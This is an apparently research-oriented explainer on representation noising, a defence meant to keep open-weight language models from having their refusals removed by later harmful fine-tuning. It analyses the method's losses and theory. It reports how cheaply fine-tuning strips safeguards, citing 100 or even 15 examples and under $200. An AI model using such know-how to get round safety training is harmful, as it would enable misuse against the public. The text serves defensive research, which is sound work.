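# Removing harmful information from a language model's activations, and whether the removal survives further fine-tuning

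## What problem is removing harmful information from a model meant to solve?

Removing harmful information from a language model's activations is meant to protect the model against people who retrain it after its release. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they publish it, but anyone who can change its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, can train those refusals away. Some defences therefore alter the model before release so that its activations on harmful text contain little that a later trainer could use. These defences work only if the removal survives further training. The best known, representation noising (RepNoise), trains the model so that these activations resemble random noise. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues introduced it in *Representation Noising* (2024).

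### From tokens to activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most current models are transformers, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe in detail in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The model first looks up a vector for each token in a table, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The vector that a layer computes for a token is called an activation or, interchangeably,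 a representation.

The attention block and the feed-forward block each compute an update and add it to the vector they receive. If x is the vector entering a layer, the attention block produces x′ = x + Attn(x), and the feed-forward block produces x′ + FFN(x′). This addition is called the residual connection. The vector at the top of the stack is therefore the sum of the original token vector and every block's update. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum for later layers to use, unless a later block cancels it. This makes information harder to erase, because blanking one layer's contribution leaves all the others in place.

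### What fine-tuning changes

Training a language model reduces a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the training text. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss: new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient. Fine-tuning continues this process on an already trained model, using a much smaller dataset.

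A gradient step changes a model's weights directly, and the activations change only as a result. But the activations also affect the step. When a weight matrix W maps an activation x to Wx, the gradient for W is the product of x and the error signal backpropagated from the output. This gives a defender a reason to alter the activations, because a later fine-tuner's updates are computed partly from them.

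Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Fine-tuners usually avoid this with low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. They freeze an original weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, A and B, whose product BA has the same shape as W, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx. *BaLoRA* (2026), which presents a later variant, explains that B usually starts at zero, so BA has no effect at first, and that fine-tuners can add BA to W after training to get an ordinary model. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the inner dimension (the rank) is 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory requirement by a factor of three. These savings help anyone adapting a model on a small budget, whatever their purpose.

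### Why refusals come off so easily

Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning. The developer shows the model dangerous requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for answers that human raters prefer, until it is likely to refuse such requests. This does not delete what the model has already learned from an enormous body of text. *Representation Noising* cites two kinds of evidence for this. Researchers who disabled parts of safety-trained networks found that the safe behaviour depended on a small proportion of the weights. Others examined the activations and found that the harmful capabilities were still present. So a fine-tuner who wants harmful answers has very little to teach the model and only needs to undo a small, recent change.

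Researchers first showed in late 2023 that fine-tuning could remove a model's safeguards. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) reports that one team did this to eight models with only 100 question-and-answer pairs. It also reports that others brought the refusal rates of several Llama 2 models close to zero for less than $200, and that as few as 15 harmful examples were enough to remove GPT-4's safeguards through its fine-tuning service. People outside laboratories were also removing safeguards. A search of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in February 2024 returned 267 results for "uncensored" models, though the search found none trained explicitly for fraud or other crimes.

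Newer models still have this problem. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, and searched over training settings for each pairing of attack and model. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while lowering the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that purely benign training samples can also compromise the safety training of instruction-tuned models, so the damage can happen even when the fine-tuner has no bad intentions.

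How a developer can protect a model depends on who holds the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. Nor can the developer recall a closed model's weights once a thief has copied them. With a fine-tuning service, customers upload data and the provider runs the training. The provider can filter the data, add safety examples during training or repair the model afterwards, although attackers can craft data that passes the filters. A developer who has published the weights can do none of this, so only changes made before release can protect the model, as Hossain and colleagues point out. They add that the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by only several months, at a time when developers of closed models warn that theirs may be crossing dangerous capability thresholds.

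### Suppressing a behaviour and removing its basis

Extra refusal training did not make a model more resistant to harmful fine-tuning in a test by Rosati and colleagues. They trained the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on refusals to 10,000 unsafe questions, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful examples. At the lowest of three learning rates, it ended with a harmfulness score of 0.75, compared with 0.47 for the same model without the extra refusal training. At the higher rates, both versions ended at around 0.75. A single model is weak evidence for a general rule, but the result fits the account of refusal as a thin covering.

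Refusal training steers a model away from harmful answers but leaves in place the computation that could produce them. Removal targets what the harmful behaviour depends on, so that undoing the steering would no longer bring the answers back. *Representation Noising* formally defines this idea using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one random variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let Z be the activations on harmful text and Y the harmful text that the model might produce. Removing information means lowering the mutual information I(Z;Y), and when it reaches zero, the activations don't help predict the text.

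A model that suppresses an answer and one that can no longer produce it may both refuse, and the difference appears only when someone inspects the activations or trains the model further. A model with no trace of the relevant knowledge can still learn it from a dataset that contains it, so removal can at most increase the training an attacker needs.

### The attacker and the defender

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* describes the problem as a threat model, a statement of what the defender and attacker can each do. The defender can act only once, before the model is released. The attacker then has the model's weights and a dataset of harmful prompts and answers, and fine-tunes the model to lower its ordinary training loss on that dataset. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness and a threshold, and the attack succeeds if the model exceeds that threshold.

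The attacker has enough data but a limited compute budget, which covers some number of training steps but is far too small to train a comparable model from scratch. Without that limit, no defense could work, because an attacker who can build a comparable model doesn't need the defended one. The paper leaves that case to controls on computing power, and it also excludes attacks that use reinforcement learning or edit the weights directly. Within the budget, an attacker with full access may change the architecture, the loss function and the training settings. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) likewise assumes an attacker who chooses the fine-tuning settings and can do a limited amount of training.

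### Four conditions for an immunized model

The same framework lists four conditions for calling a model "immunized". Below, M is the undefended model, M′ the defended one, t the number of training steps since release, f a measure of harmfulness and g a measure of useful capability.

The purpose of the defence is resistance, which can be strong or weak. Under strong resistance, f(M′) stays at or below the threshold φ for every number of training steps t. Under weak resistance, f(M′) may eventually pass φ, and the defender tries to make this take as many steps as possible, ideally more than the attacker's budget allows. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests setting φ to the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. A looser standard would require only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack. The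 paper accepts this as an interim research goal but not as a real defence.

The second condition is stability. On a harmless reference dataset, and before any further training, the treated model's score g(M′) should be approximately equal to the original model's score g(M). This condition is needed because a model that produced only gibberish would resist harmful fine-tuning perfectly. Researchers usually check stability with standard capability tests.

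Generalization is needed because the defender doesn't know what data the attacker will use. The defender builds M′ using one set of harmful examples, and M′ must resist an attack that uses a second set that doesn't overlap with the first. In the in-domain version, both sets come from the same kind of material, such as two batches of toxic text. In the cross-domain version, they come from different kinds, as when a model defended with toxic text must withstand training on harmful questions and answers. The cross-domain version is much harder to satisfy and closer to what a developer who publishes weights would face.

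The last condition, trainability, is optional because a model that nobody could fine-tune for anything would still be safe from harmful fine-tuning. It requires the defended model to reach about the same performance on a harmless task after t₁ steps of fine-tuning as the undefended model reaches after t₂ steps, where t₁ and t₂ differ by at most a small tolerance ε. People adapt open models for many legitimate purposes, and a defence that blocked this would give them a reason to break it. Trainability is in tension with generalization, since the defence has to obstruct learning from unseen harmful data without obstructing learning from unseen harmless data.

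### How researchers measure harm

Three measures recur in tests of these defences, and each has blind spots.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 333,963 labelled question-and-answer pairs covering 14 categories of harm, from animal abuse to terrorism. A small 2023 model, Alpaca-7B, wrote the answers. Paid annotators marked each pair safe or unsafe and agreed with one another about 82% of the time. Researchers use the unsafe pairs as attack data and the labels to train a classifier. The harmfulness score in *Representation Noising* is the average probability of harm that such a classifier assigns to a model's answers to unseen questions. The classifier is decent, with an F1 score of 0.87 (1 would mean no misses and no false alarms). The chat version of Llama 2 had a harmfulness score of 0.05 before any attack and about 0.75 after a strong one.

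A high score means that the answers resemble the unsafe answers in the dataset, not that they are correct or useful. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a randomly initialised network, which had never learned any language, on 10,000 BeaverTails examples, and it scored as high as 0.86. A low score can mean that the model refuses or that it no longer produces fluent text. Several of the zeros recorded for attacked models came from garbled output.

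The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is the common test of a model's hazardous knowledge, as opposed to its willingness to help with misuse. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) assembled 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing yields 25%. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, they chose questions on material that leads up to hazardous knowledge or is close to it. A model that scores near 25% probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with misuse, provided that it can still answer multiple-choice questions on other subjects. A score well below 25% would be suspicious, because a model can consistently avoid the right option only if something in it still distinguishes that option from the rest. A model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine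 separate facts into a working plan.

StrongREJECT measures whether a model gives a usable answer to a forbidden request. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) introduced it because earlier measures counted almost any non-refusal as a success, even when the answer was vacuous. It has 313 prompts, and a second language model grades each reply by the formula (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2. "Refused" is either 0 or 1, and the other two ratings range from 0 to 1. A reply that does not refuse and is rated 1 for convincing and 0.5 for specific scores 0.75. This grader's ranking of 17 jailbreak methods closely matched the ranking by human raters, with a correlation of 0.85, and a smaller grader trained to imitate it reached 0.90.

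A model can score zero on StrongREJECT by refusing or by giving an answer with no useful content. It can also score high with an answer that is convincing but false. When Hossain and colleagues stopped limiting how much capability a model could lose in an attack, some attacked models scored as very harmful even though the attack had badly damaged their general abilities. Souly and colleagues also chose StrongREJECT questions that a person with internet access could answer within an hour, which makes grading easier and avoids spreading dangerous material. A high score therefore shows that a model will comply, but is little evidence that it could supply expertise that is hard to find elsewhere.

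## How does representation noising work?

RepNoise is an extra round of training that a developer runs on a safety-trained model before release. The training data pair each harmful question with a harmful answer and a safe one, usually a refusal. Rosati and colleagues train the model to keep giving the safe answer and to assign a low probability to the harmful one. They also train it so that its activations on the harmful answer resemble random noise. The noise is only a target during training, and the released model has no random component.

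The loss function has one term for each of these aims:

total loss = stability loss + (noise weight × noise loss) − (ascent weight × ascent loss)

Training reduces the total, so it reduces the stability and noise losses and increases the ascent loss, which is subtracted. The developer chooses the two weights in advance.

### What each term would do alone

The stability loss is the ordinary next-token loss on harmless text. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues describe its purpose as preserving general capabilities on harmless tasks. But in the main experiment, the harmless text was the safe halves of the pairs, so the model practised refusing rather than translation or arithmetic. On its own, this loss would be more refusal training, which did nothing to protect Llama 2 against harmful fine-tuning. It is more useful alongside the other two terms because it counteracts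 the damage they can do to the model's ability to write.

The ascent loss is the same next-token loss, computed on the harmful answers, but training increases it. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token is 0.7. At a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6, and at one in a million it is 13.8. The loss has no upper limit, so training on this term alone could keep making the harmful text less likely indefinitely. Because the same weights produce all of the model's text, this can damage its general command of language. The term also doesn't train the model to refuse. When Rosati and colleagues applied gradient ascent alone to the chat version of Llama 2, its harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to 0.24 before any attack.

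The noise loss measures how far the activations on harmful answers are from a standard Gaussian distribution, in which the coordinates are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The theoretical reason for including it is that activations with this distribution regardless of the harmful text would carry no information about the text. But the noise loss doesn't depend on what the model predicts, so a layer's activations could move partway towards a Gaussian while later layers still used them to predict harmful text. In the paper's ablation, a model trained without the ascent loss was no harder to attack than an untreated one.

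### One training step

To build the pairs, Rosati and colleagues took the unsafe questions with unsafe answers from BeaverTails. They then had Llama 2 answer the same questions and kept the answers that their harmfulness classifier rated safe. This gave them 18,106 pairs. In one pair, the question is a request for tips on picking pockets, the harmful answer begins a list of tips, and the safe answer is a refusal.

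This procedure relies on a model that already refuses harmful requests. In their conference slides, Rosati and colleagues list the need for paired data and prior safety training among the method's limitations.

**Masking the question.** At each step, the trainer takes a batch of pairs and computes the stability loss on the safe texts. The harmful texts supply the other two losses, but they begin with the same questions as the safe ones. If the noise loss covered the question, training would scramble the activations that the model needs in order to recognise what it should refuse. The ascent loss would also penalise the model for predicting the question's tokens while the stability loss rewarded it for predicting the same tokens. The trainer therefore builds a mask of the tokens that the two texts share and leaves them out of the noise and ascent losses. (The pseudocode multiplies the harmful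 text by this mask, which would literally keep the shared tokens and drop the rest. The authors' explanation shows that they intend the opposite.)

The mask only partly protects the question. Every token passes through the same weights, and the answer's activations depend on the question through attention. So a gradient step that scrambles the answer's activations can also change how the model processes the question, and only the stability loss works against that change.

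**Choosing the activations.** RepNoise uses the output of each layer's feed-forward block (MLP) before the residual connection adds it to the block's input. Rosati and colleagues chose this point because the vector after the addition resembles the previous layer's, so it reveals less about the current layer's contribution. They also tried other points, including the output of the attention block, and found them less effective.

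The noise loss applies to each feed-forward update, but not directly to the running sum that the model passes from layer to layer. Even if every update on a harmful answer looked like perfect noise, the sum would still include the original token vectors and whatever the attention blocks had added. Training can also change the attention blocks, but the noise loss affects them only through their influence on the feed-forward updates.

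A model normally applies its language-model head, the matrix that produces the token scores, only after the last layer. RepNoise applies it to the feed-forward update of every layer and computes a next-token loss on the harmful answer each time. The tuned lens, an interpretability technique, similarly shows which tokens a model ranks highest partway through its computation. If the loss at layer 12 is low, that layer's update already points towards the next token of the harmful answer, and training raises the loss. If the loss were computed only after the last layer, training could make harmful text unlikely by changing the last few layers and leaving the earlier ones intact.

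The head can fail to pick up some of the harmful information in a layer. During the model's original training, the head received only the final vector, and nothing forced each layer's separate update into a form the head could read. A layer might therefore hold information about the harmful answer in some other form, which the ascent loss at that layer would not detect. The noise loss doesn't depend on the head, so it could in principle remove this information too.

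The trainer averages the harmful-answer losses over all the layers and takes the logarithm of that average, ℓ. Rosati and colleagues added this step because the ascent loss can become very large and dominate the total. The gradient of log ℓ is the gradient of ℓ divided by ℓ, so the push to increase the loss weakens as the loss grows. The logarithm halves the gradient when ℓ is 2 and divides it by 20 when ℓ is 20. The push never stops entirely, because the logarithm has no upper limit either.

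Since the logarithm applies to the average loss across layers, a high loss at one layer also shrinks the gradients at the others. Suppose a network had only two layers, each with a loss of 2. The average would be 2, and the logarithm would multiply both layers' gradients by 0.5. If the loss at one layer then rose to 18, the average would be 10 and the multiplier would fall to 0.1 for both layers, even though the other layer's loss was still 2.

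For the noise loss, the trainer draws fresh Gaussian vectors at every layer, measures how far the layer's activations are from them, and averages the results. The full calculation is then:

total loss = stability loss + noise weight × (average distance to noise over layers) − ascent weight × log(average harmful-answer loss over layers)

A single gradient step on this total updates the model's weights, and the trainer moves on to the next batch.

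### Why RepNoise uses maximum mean discrepancy

In their derivation, Rosati and colleagues define the noise loss as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The KL divergence from P to Q is the average of log(P(z)/Q(z)) over z drawn from P. Calculating it directly requires the probability density of both distributions at each z. There is a formula for the density of a Gaussian, but no one has one for the density of a model's activations on harmful text. The trainer has only samples of these activations, each a vector of thousands of numbers, and one batch is far too small to estimate a density in that many dimensions.

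Rosati and colleagues also object that KL divergence is not a true distance. For one thing, it depends on the order of the distributions. For two Gaussians centred on zero, with standard deviations 1 and 2, the divergence is 0.32 from the first to the second and 0.81 from the second to the first.

They therefore replaced it with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of samples directly. MMD relies on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two points are. The Gaussian kernel is

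k(z, w) = exp(−‖z − w‖² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ determines how quickly it falls. If z and z′ are independent draws from P, and w and w′ are independent draws from Q, then

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(z, w)] + E[k(w, w′)]

where E stands for the average. The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If the two distributions match, points from different sets are as similar on average as points from the same set, and the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the converse also holds: the MMD between two distributions is zero only if they are identical.

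For example, suppose the activations are the numbers 0 and 2, the noise is −1 and 1, and the kernel width is 1. The activations form four ordered pairs, including each point paired with itself. The two self-pairs score 1, and the two pairs at distance 2 score exp(−2) ≈ 0.135, for an average of 0.568. The noise points are also 2 apart, so their average is the same. Between the sets, three pairs are at distance 1 and score 0.607 each, while the pair at distance 3 scores 0.011, for an average of 0.458. The squared MMD is 0.568 − 2 × 0.458 + 0.568 ≈ 0.22.

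The table shows what happens when the activations move and the noise stays at −1 and 1.

| Activations | Average similarity within activations | Average similarity to noise | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0.568 | 0.458 | 0.22 |
| −0.5 and 1.5 | 0.568 | 0.533 | 0.07 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.35 |

The squared MMD falls smoothly to zero as the activations move towards the noise. Because it is smooth, its gradient shows which way to move each activation, so a trainer can use it as a loss. In the last row, both activations are at 0, the mean of the noise, yet the squared MMD is higher than at the start. The activations must match the noise's spread as well as its mean, so collapsing them all to a single point does not minimise the loss.

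Real activations have far more dimensions, which makes the kernel width important. Two independent draws from a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions typically have a squared distance of about 8,192. With a width of 1, the kernel value for that pair would be exp(−4,096), which a computer rounds to zero. Almost every pair of distinct points would also get a value of zero, and the gradient would vanish. RepNoise uses a multi-kernel version of MMD, which combines Gaussian kernels of several widths so that at least one is more likely to be sensitive to the distances that occur.

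The number of dimensions may also help explain why RepNoise is so sensitive to its training settings. At each step, the noise loss acts on thousands of numbers for every unmasked token in every layer. Rosati and colleagues suspect that noising so many numbers makes the outcome highly variable. They suggest projecting the activations onto the few directions that hold the most important information, then applying noise only there.

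### The origin of the method in non-transferable learning

Rosati and colleagues took their use of MMD from work on protecting intellectual property. In *Non-Transferable Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried to build image classifiers that perform well on data their owner has authorised and badly on other data. They give the example of a company that trains a recommendation system on data from adults and wants to prevent its use on teenagers.

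Their basic loss function already resembles the combination of stability and ascent losses:

loss = authorised-data loss − min(1, 0.1 × unauthorised-data loss)

Training on this objective improves the model on authorised data and worsens it on unauthorised data. The cap of 1 serves the same purpose as the logarithm in RepNoise. Once the unauthorised-data loss reaches 10, the second term stays at 1 and stops pushing the loss up, whereas RepNoise would keep pushing at a tenth of the strength.

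Wang and colleagues divided the network into a feature extractor, which computes the activations, and a classifier on top of it. They saw that training with this loss might change only the classifier and leave the activations on both kinds of data much as they were. Someone with a small number of labelled examples could then restore the model's performance by fine-tuning the classifier. To prevent this, they multiplied the unauthorised-data loss by a term based on the MMD between the two sets of activations, so that training would also push the two sets apart. RepNoise acts on activations for much the same reason, since raising the loss on harmful text can leave the information needed to produce that text in the lower layers.

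Wang and colleagues use MMD to maximise the distance between activations on authorised and unauthorised data, while Rosati and colleagues use it to minimise the distance between activations on harmful text and Gaussian noise. Activations on unauthorised data can be far from those on authorised data and still form neat clusters, which a new classifier could learn to tell apart. The noise loss penalises such clusters because they would not look Gaussian.

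RepNoise also intervenes at every layer, whereas non-transferable learning applies MMD only at the output of the feature extractor. Wang and colleagues use the kernel exp(−‖z − z′‖²), which is narrower than the one in the worked example. With their kernel, the same starting samples would give a squared MMD of about 0.47 instead of 0.22, so MMD values are comparable only when the kernels match.

Rosati and colleagues justify the ascent loss with a theorem, also from Wang and colleagues, that links a higher prediction loss to lower mutual information between activations and labels. They write in *Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety*, a post about their wider research programme, that *Self-Destructing Models* first introduced them to the problem. That earlier project tried to make models hard to adapt to harmful uses through meta-learning, which Rosati and colleagues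 think may take too much compute for large language models.

### Training settings and the swapped symbols

For the main experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained the 32-layer Llama-2-7B-chat for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on 10,000 pairs. They used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate that rose to 2 × 10⁻⁵ over the first tenth of training and then declined along a cosine curve. They give the batch size as 8 in their training details and as 4 in their cost estimate. These would agree if each batch held four pairs, or eight texts.

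They chose these settings through a grid search over five values of one weight, six of the other, seven learning rates and three training lengths, which gives 630 combinations if the grid was complete. The best settings differed between tasks and models. To defend against training on toxic text, they used only 351 pairs, trained for four epochs and chose different weights. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and a series of smaller Qwen models, the best learning rate was 10⁻³, fifty times as high as in the main experiment.

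The RepNoise paper gives two inconsistent definitions of the loss weights. In the equation for the loss, α multiplies the noise loss and β multiplies the ascent loss, but the pseudocode swaps them. The main experiment used α = 1 and β = 0.001, so someone reproducing it would apply the weight of 0.001 to the ascent loss if they followed the equation, but to the noise loss if they followed the pseudocode.

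The rest of the paper contains evidence for both readings. In discussing their hyperparameter search, Rosati and colleagues describe β as controlling the amount of noising and α as the weight on ascent, which matches the pseudocode. In discussing a test of what can be read from the activations, they explain that lowering β puts less emphasis on increasing the loss on harmful examples, which matches the equation. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* later used RepNoise for comparison with the same two values, but its description of the settings doesn't specify which value belongs to which term either.

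The pseudocode is probably more reliable. Rosati and colleagues present it as the full implementation, and it agrees with their discussion of the hyperparameter search that produced the weights. If the pseudocode is right, the noise loss had a weight of 0.001 and the ascent loss a weight of 1.

That would make the noise loss a very small part of the total. With a single Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD cannot exceed 2, so a weight of 0.001 limits its contribution to 0.002 for each kernel. A small term can still noticeably affect training, because the updates depend on its gradient, not its size. In the ablation, removing the noise loss left the model much weaker against longer attacks. But if this reading is right, most of the method's numerical effect comes from gradient ascent rather than the noise loss.

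### Time and memory

Running representation noising on 10,000 pairs took 1 hour and 52 minutes on four Nvidia A40 graphics processors. Rosati and colleagues estimated the cost at 2.80 Canadian dollars, using July 2024 rental prices and rounding the time up to two hours. Harmful fine-tuning on 10,000 examples took 26 minutes, so the defence took about four times as long as the attack. The defence's peak memory use was 26.37 GB per processor, about 27% more than the attack's 20.81 GB.

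Most of the extra time comes from applying the language-model head at every layer, one layer after another. In Llama-2-7B, the head is a matrix with about 131 million entries. Applying it 31 more times adds roughly 4 billion multiplications per token, compared with fewer than 7 billion for an ordinary forward pass.

These figures cover one run with settings already chosen. Running all 630 combinations in the grid at $2.80 each would cost more than $1,700, even if every run lasted only one epoch. That is cheap for a company that trains language models, but a developer who has to repeat the search for each new model would need to budget for it as well as the final run.

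## Why would noise leave a later fine-tuner with nothing to learn from?

Supporters of representation noising give two conflicting explanations of it. The intuitive one is that random activations give a fine-tuner nothing to work with. Li and colleagues, for example, describe the target as a noise distribution "devoid of informative structure". The formal one is a theorem in the RepNoise paper about how likely training is to arrive at harmful weights. Rosati and colleagues prove it by arguing that the defence makes gradients on harmful text larger, but the intuitive explanation requires those gradients to average out to zero. Neither explanation is correct as stated. Later experiments suggest that RepNoise slows some attacks by making the loss nearly flat around the weights, and that a fine-tuner can get past this flat region.

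### The probability of reaching harmful weights

The theorem builds on work about transfer between tasks. Achille, Mbeng and Soatto (2018), in *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*, asked why a network trained on one task sometimes learns another easily and sometimes fails to learn it at all. They treated training as motion through a landscape in which each point is a setting of all the weights and the height is the loss on the new task. Gradient descent moves the weights downhill, while the random choice of examples at each step jostles them. Training therefore gets from one point to another only with some probability, which they split into two factors:

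probability = static factor × reachability factor

The static factor depends only on the difference in loss between the two points. The reachability factor adds up the paths between them, giving more weight to those that noisy gradient descent is likely to take. If there are no likely paths, fine-tuning will probably fail even when the drop in loss is large.

Achille and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers, but not on language models. When they gave more of the training images random labels, a network took longer to converge, roughly as predicted. The time it took to fine-tune a network from one image dataset to another also tracked the predicted distance between the two.

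Rosati and colleagues applied a simplified formula to harmful fine-tuning. If θ₀ stands for the released weights, θ* for the weights that minimise the loss L on harmful text, and ∇L for the gradient, then

probability of getting from θ₀ to θ* ≈ exp(−[L(θ*) − L(θ₀)]) × ∫ exp(−∫ ∇L dt)

The inner integral is over time along a single path, and the outer one sums over paths. The defender controls only θ₀, the released weights, and tries to choose them to make this probability as small as possible.

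### From training paths to mutual information

Theorem 1 states that the best choice of θ₀ minimises I(X;Z), the mutual information between the harmful inputs X and the model's activations Z on them. The argument has three steps:

1. Raising the loss on harmful text lowers I(Z;Y), the mutual information between the activations and the harmful text to be predicted. This is the result borrowed from non-transferable learning.
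2. Raising the loss also makes θ* harder to reach. It widens the gap between L(θ₀) and L(θ*) and, the authors argue, enlarges the gradients along the way, which they treat as a measure of a path's difficulty.
3. Lowering I(X;Z) lowers I(Z;Y), so it should obstruct training in the same way as raising the loss.

The third step relies on the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. A model computes Z from X, so any information Z contains about Y must have come through X. Therefore, I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), and if I(X;Z) is zero, I(Z;Y) must be zero too.

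But the inequality gives only an upper bound on how much the activations reveal about the answer. Suppose the activations carry 100 bits about the prompt, of which 10 help to predict the answer. A defence could remove the 90 irrelevant bits and leave a fine-tuner all 10 useful ones. The theorem therefore guarantees little unless the defence gets I(X;Z) close to zero.

Swapping two rows of the language-model head is a counterexample to the first step. The swap would make the model confuse two tokens, which would raise its loss on text containing them, but it would not change the activations or I(Z;Y).

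The reverse relationship is sounder, because the information in a given set of activations limits how low the average loss can go. The loss cannot fall below H(Y) − I(Z;Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the next token and I(Z;Y) is the information the activations carry about it. If four tokens are equally likely and the activations carry no information about which comes next, the average loss is at least ln 4, or about 1.39. This limit would be a strong defence if the activations stayed fixed, but fine-tuning changes them.

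### Simplifications and a sign error

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge three simplifications. They drop the random jostling from the formula because, they say, including it would only lower the probability of reaching θ*. They also set to zero a divergence term, which measures whether the gradient flow spreads out or converges around a path and depends on the curvature of the loss. They call this a strong assumption and accept that the term might play a major role, but estimating it would require second derivatives. The third simplification is to omit the squares and fractions in the reachability factor, which makes the formula easier to read.

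Dropping the randomness has a drawback that they don't discuss. In the original theory, the strength of the randomness is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so the simplified formula leaves out two settings that an attacker can choose freely.

By itself, the static factor also makes the descent more probable when the starting loss is higher, although the proof counts a higher starting loss as an obstacle. Suppose the minimum loss L(θ*) is 1. If the released model's loss is 2, the static factor is e¹, or about 2.7. If a defence raises that loss to 5, the factor becomes e⁴, or about 55.

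The argument about gradients has a similar problem. In the original theory, a path is improbable when the weights move at a speed that doesn't match the gradient, and steepness alone doesn't make it improbable. The squared gradient appears in the reachability factor only because Achille and colleagues rearranged the formula to separate out the static factor.

If a path follows the gradient exactly, the two factors cancel, leaving only the divergence term, which the RepNoise proof sets to zero. In units where twice the noise strength equals 1, a fall in loss from 5 to 1 gives a static factor of e⁴ and a reachability factor of e⁻⁴. If the loss starts at 9 instead, the factors are e⁸ and e⁻⁸. Their product is 1 in both cases, so raising the starting loss has no effect.

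Raising the loss also doesn't necessarily make the gradients much larger. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score is p − 1. When p falls from 0.01 to one in a million, the loss triples, but the size of this gradient only grows from 0.99 to 0.999999. The gradients for the weights also depend on the activations and the later layers, so they could still grow, but Theorem 1 gives no reason to expect it. The theorem motivates the noise loss but doesn't guarantee that a model trained with that loss will resist fine-tuning.

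### The gradient in a single layer

The intuitive argument is easier to follow and needs none of this theory. It starts from the fact that the gradient for a weight matrix is the output error e times the activation x, or exᵀ. If x has mean zero and is independent of e, the expected gradient is

E[exᵀ] = E[e] E[x]ᵀ = 0

Consider a layer with a single weight w, which starts at 0. Its output is wx, the target y is either 1 or −1, and the loss is ½(wx − y)². The gradient for w is (wx − y)x, which is −yx at the start.

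| Activation x | Target y | Gradient for w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 |

If the activation always matches the target, only the first two rows occur. The average gradient is −1, so training raises w towards 1, which solves the task. If the activation is independent of the target, all four rows are equally common and the average gradient is 0, so training does not move w on average.

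Once w is no longer 0, the error includes wx and so depends on the activation. The average gradient in the independent case is then w, so training moves the weight back towards 0, where the noise has no effect on the layer's output.

This contradicts the theorem's explanation of why the defence works. In the simplified formula, large gradients are supposed to push the reachability factor towards zero, but a path with no gradient has a factor of e⁰ = 1. If RepNoise removed the gradient, the harmful weights would be easier to reach according to the formula.

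In a RepNoise model, a given prompt produces the same activations on every pass through the data, whereas the intuition also assumes that x is a fresh random draw every time. A fine-tuner can therefore exploit any chance relationship between those activations and the correct answers. With thousands of coordinates per activation, there will be many such relationships in a small dataset.

### Looking like noise while keeping the information

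Rosati and colleagues define the noise loss as a comparison between a Gaussian and the distribution of activations given each input, p(z|x). But a deterministic model produces a single vector for each position in a given prompt, and training cannot turn that vector into a Gaussian distribution.

The implementation uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare the activations from a whole batch with a batch of noise. This tests only the pooled distribution, p(z). An identity for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure in the original definition, shows what gets lost. With N for the Gaussian,

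average over prompts of KL(p(z|x) ‖ N) = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z) ‖ N)

The left side is the noise loss as defined. MMD replaces only the last term, the mismatch between the pooled activations and noise. It doesn't penalise I(X;Z), the quantity that should be minimised according to Theorem 1.

For example, suppose a model gives four equally likely prompts the activations −1.15, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.15. These are the medians of four equally probable slices of a standard Gaussian, so together they look like a small Gaussian sample. Yet each activation identifies its prompt, so the mutual information between prompt and activation is 2 bits, the maximum for four equally likely prompts.

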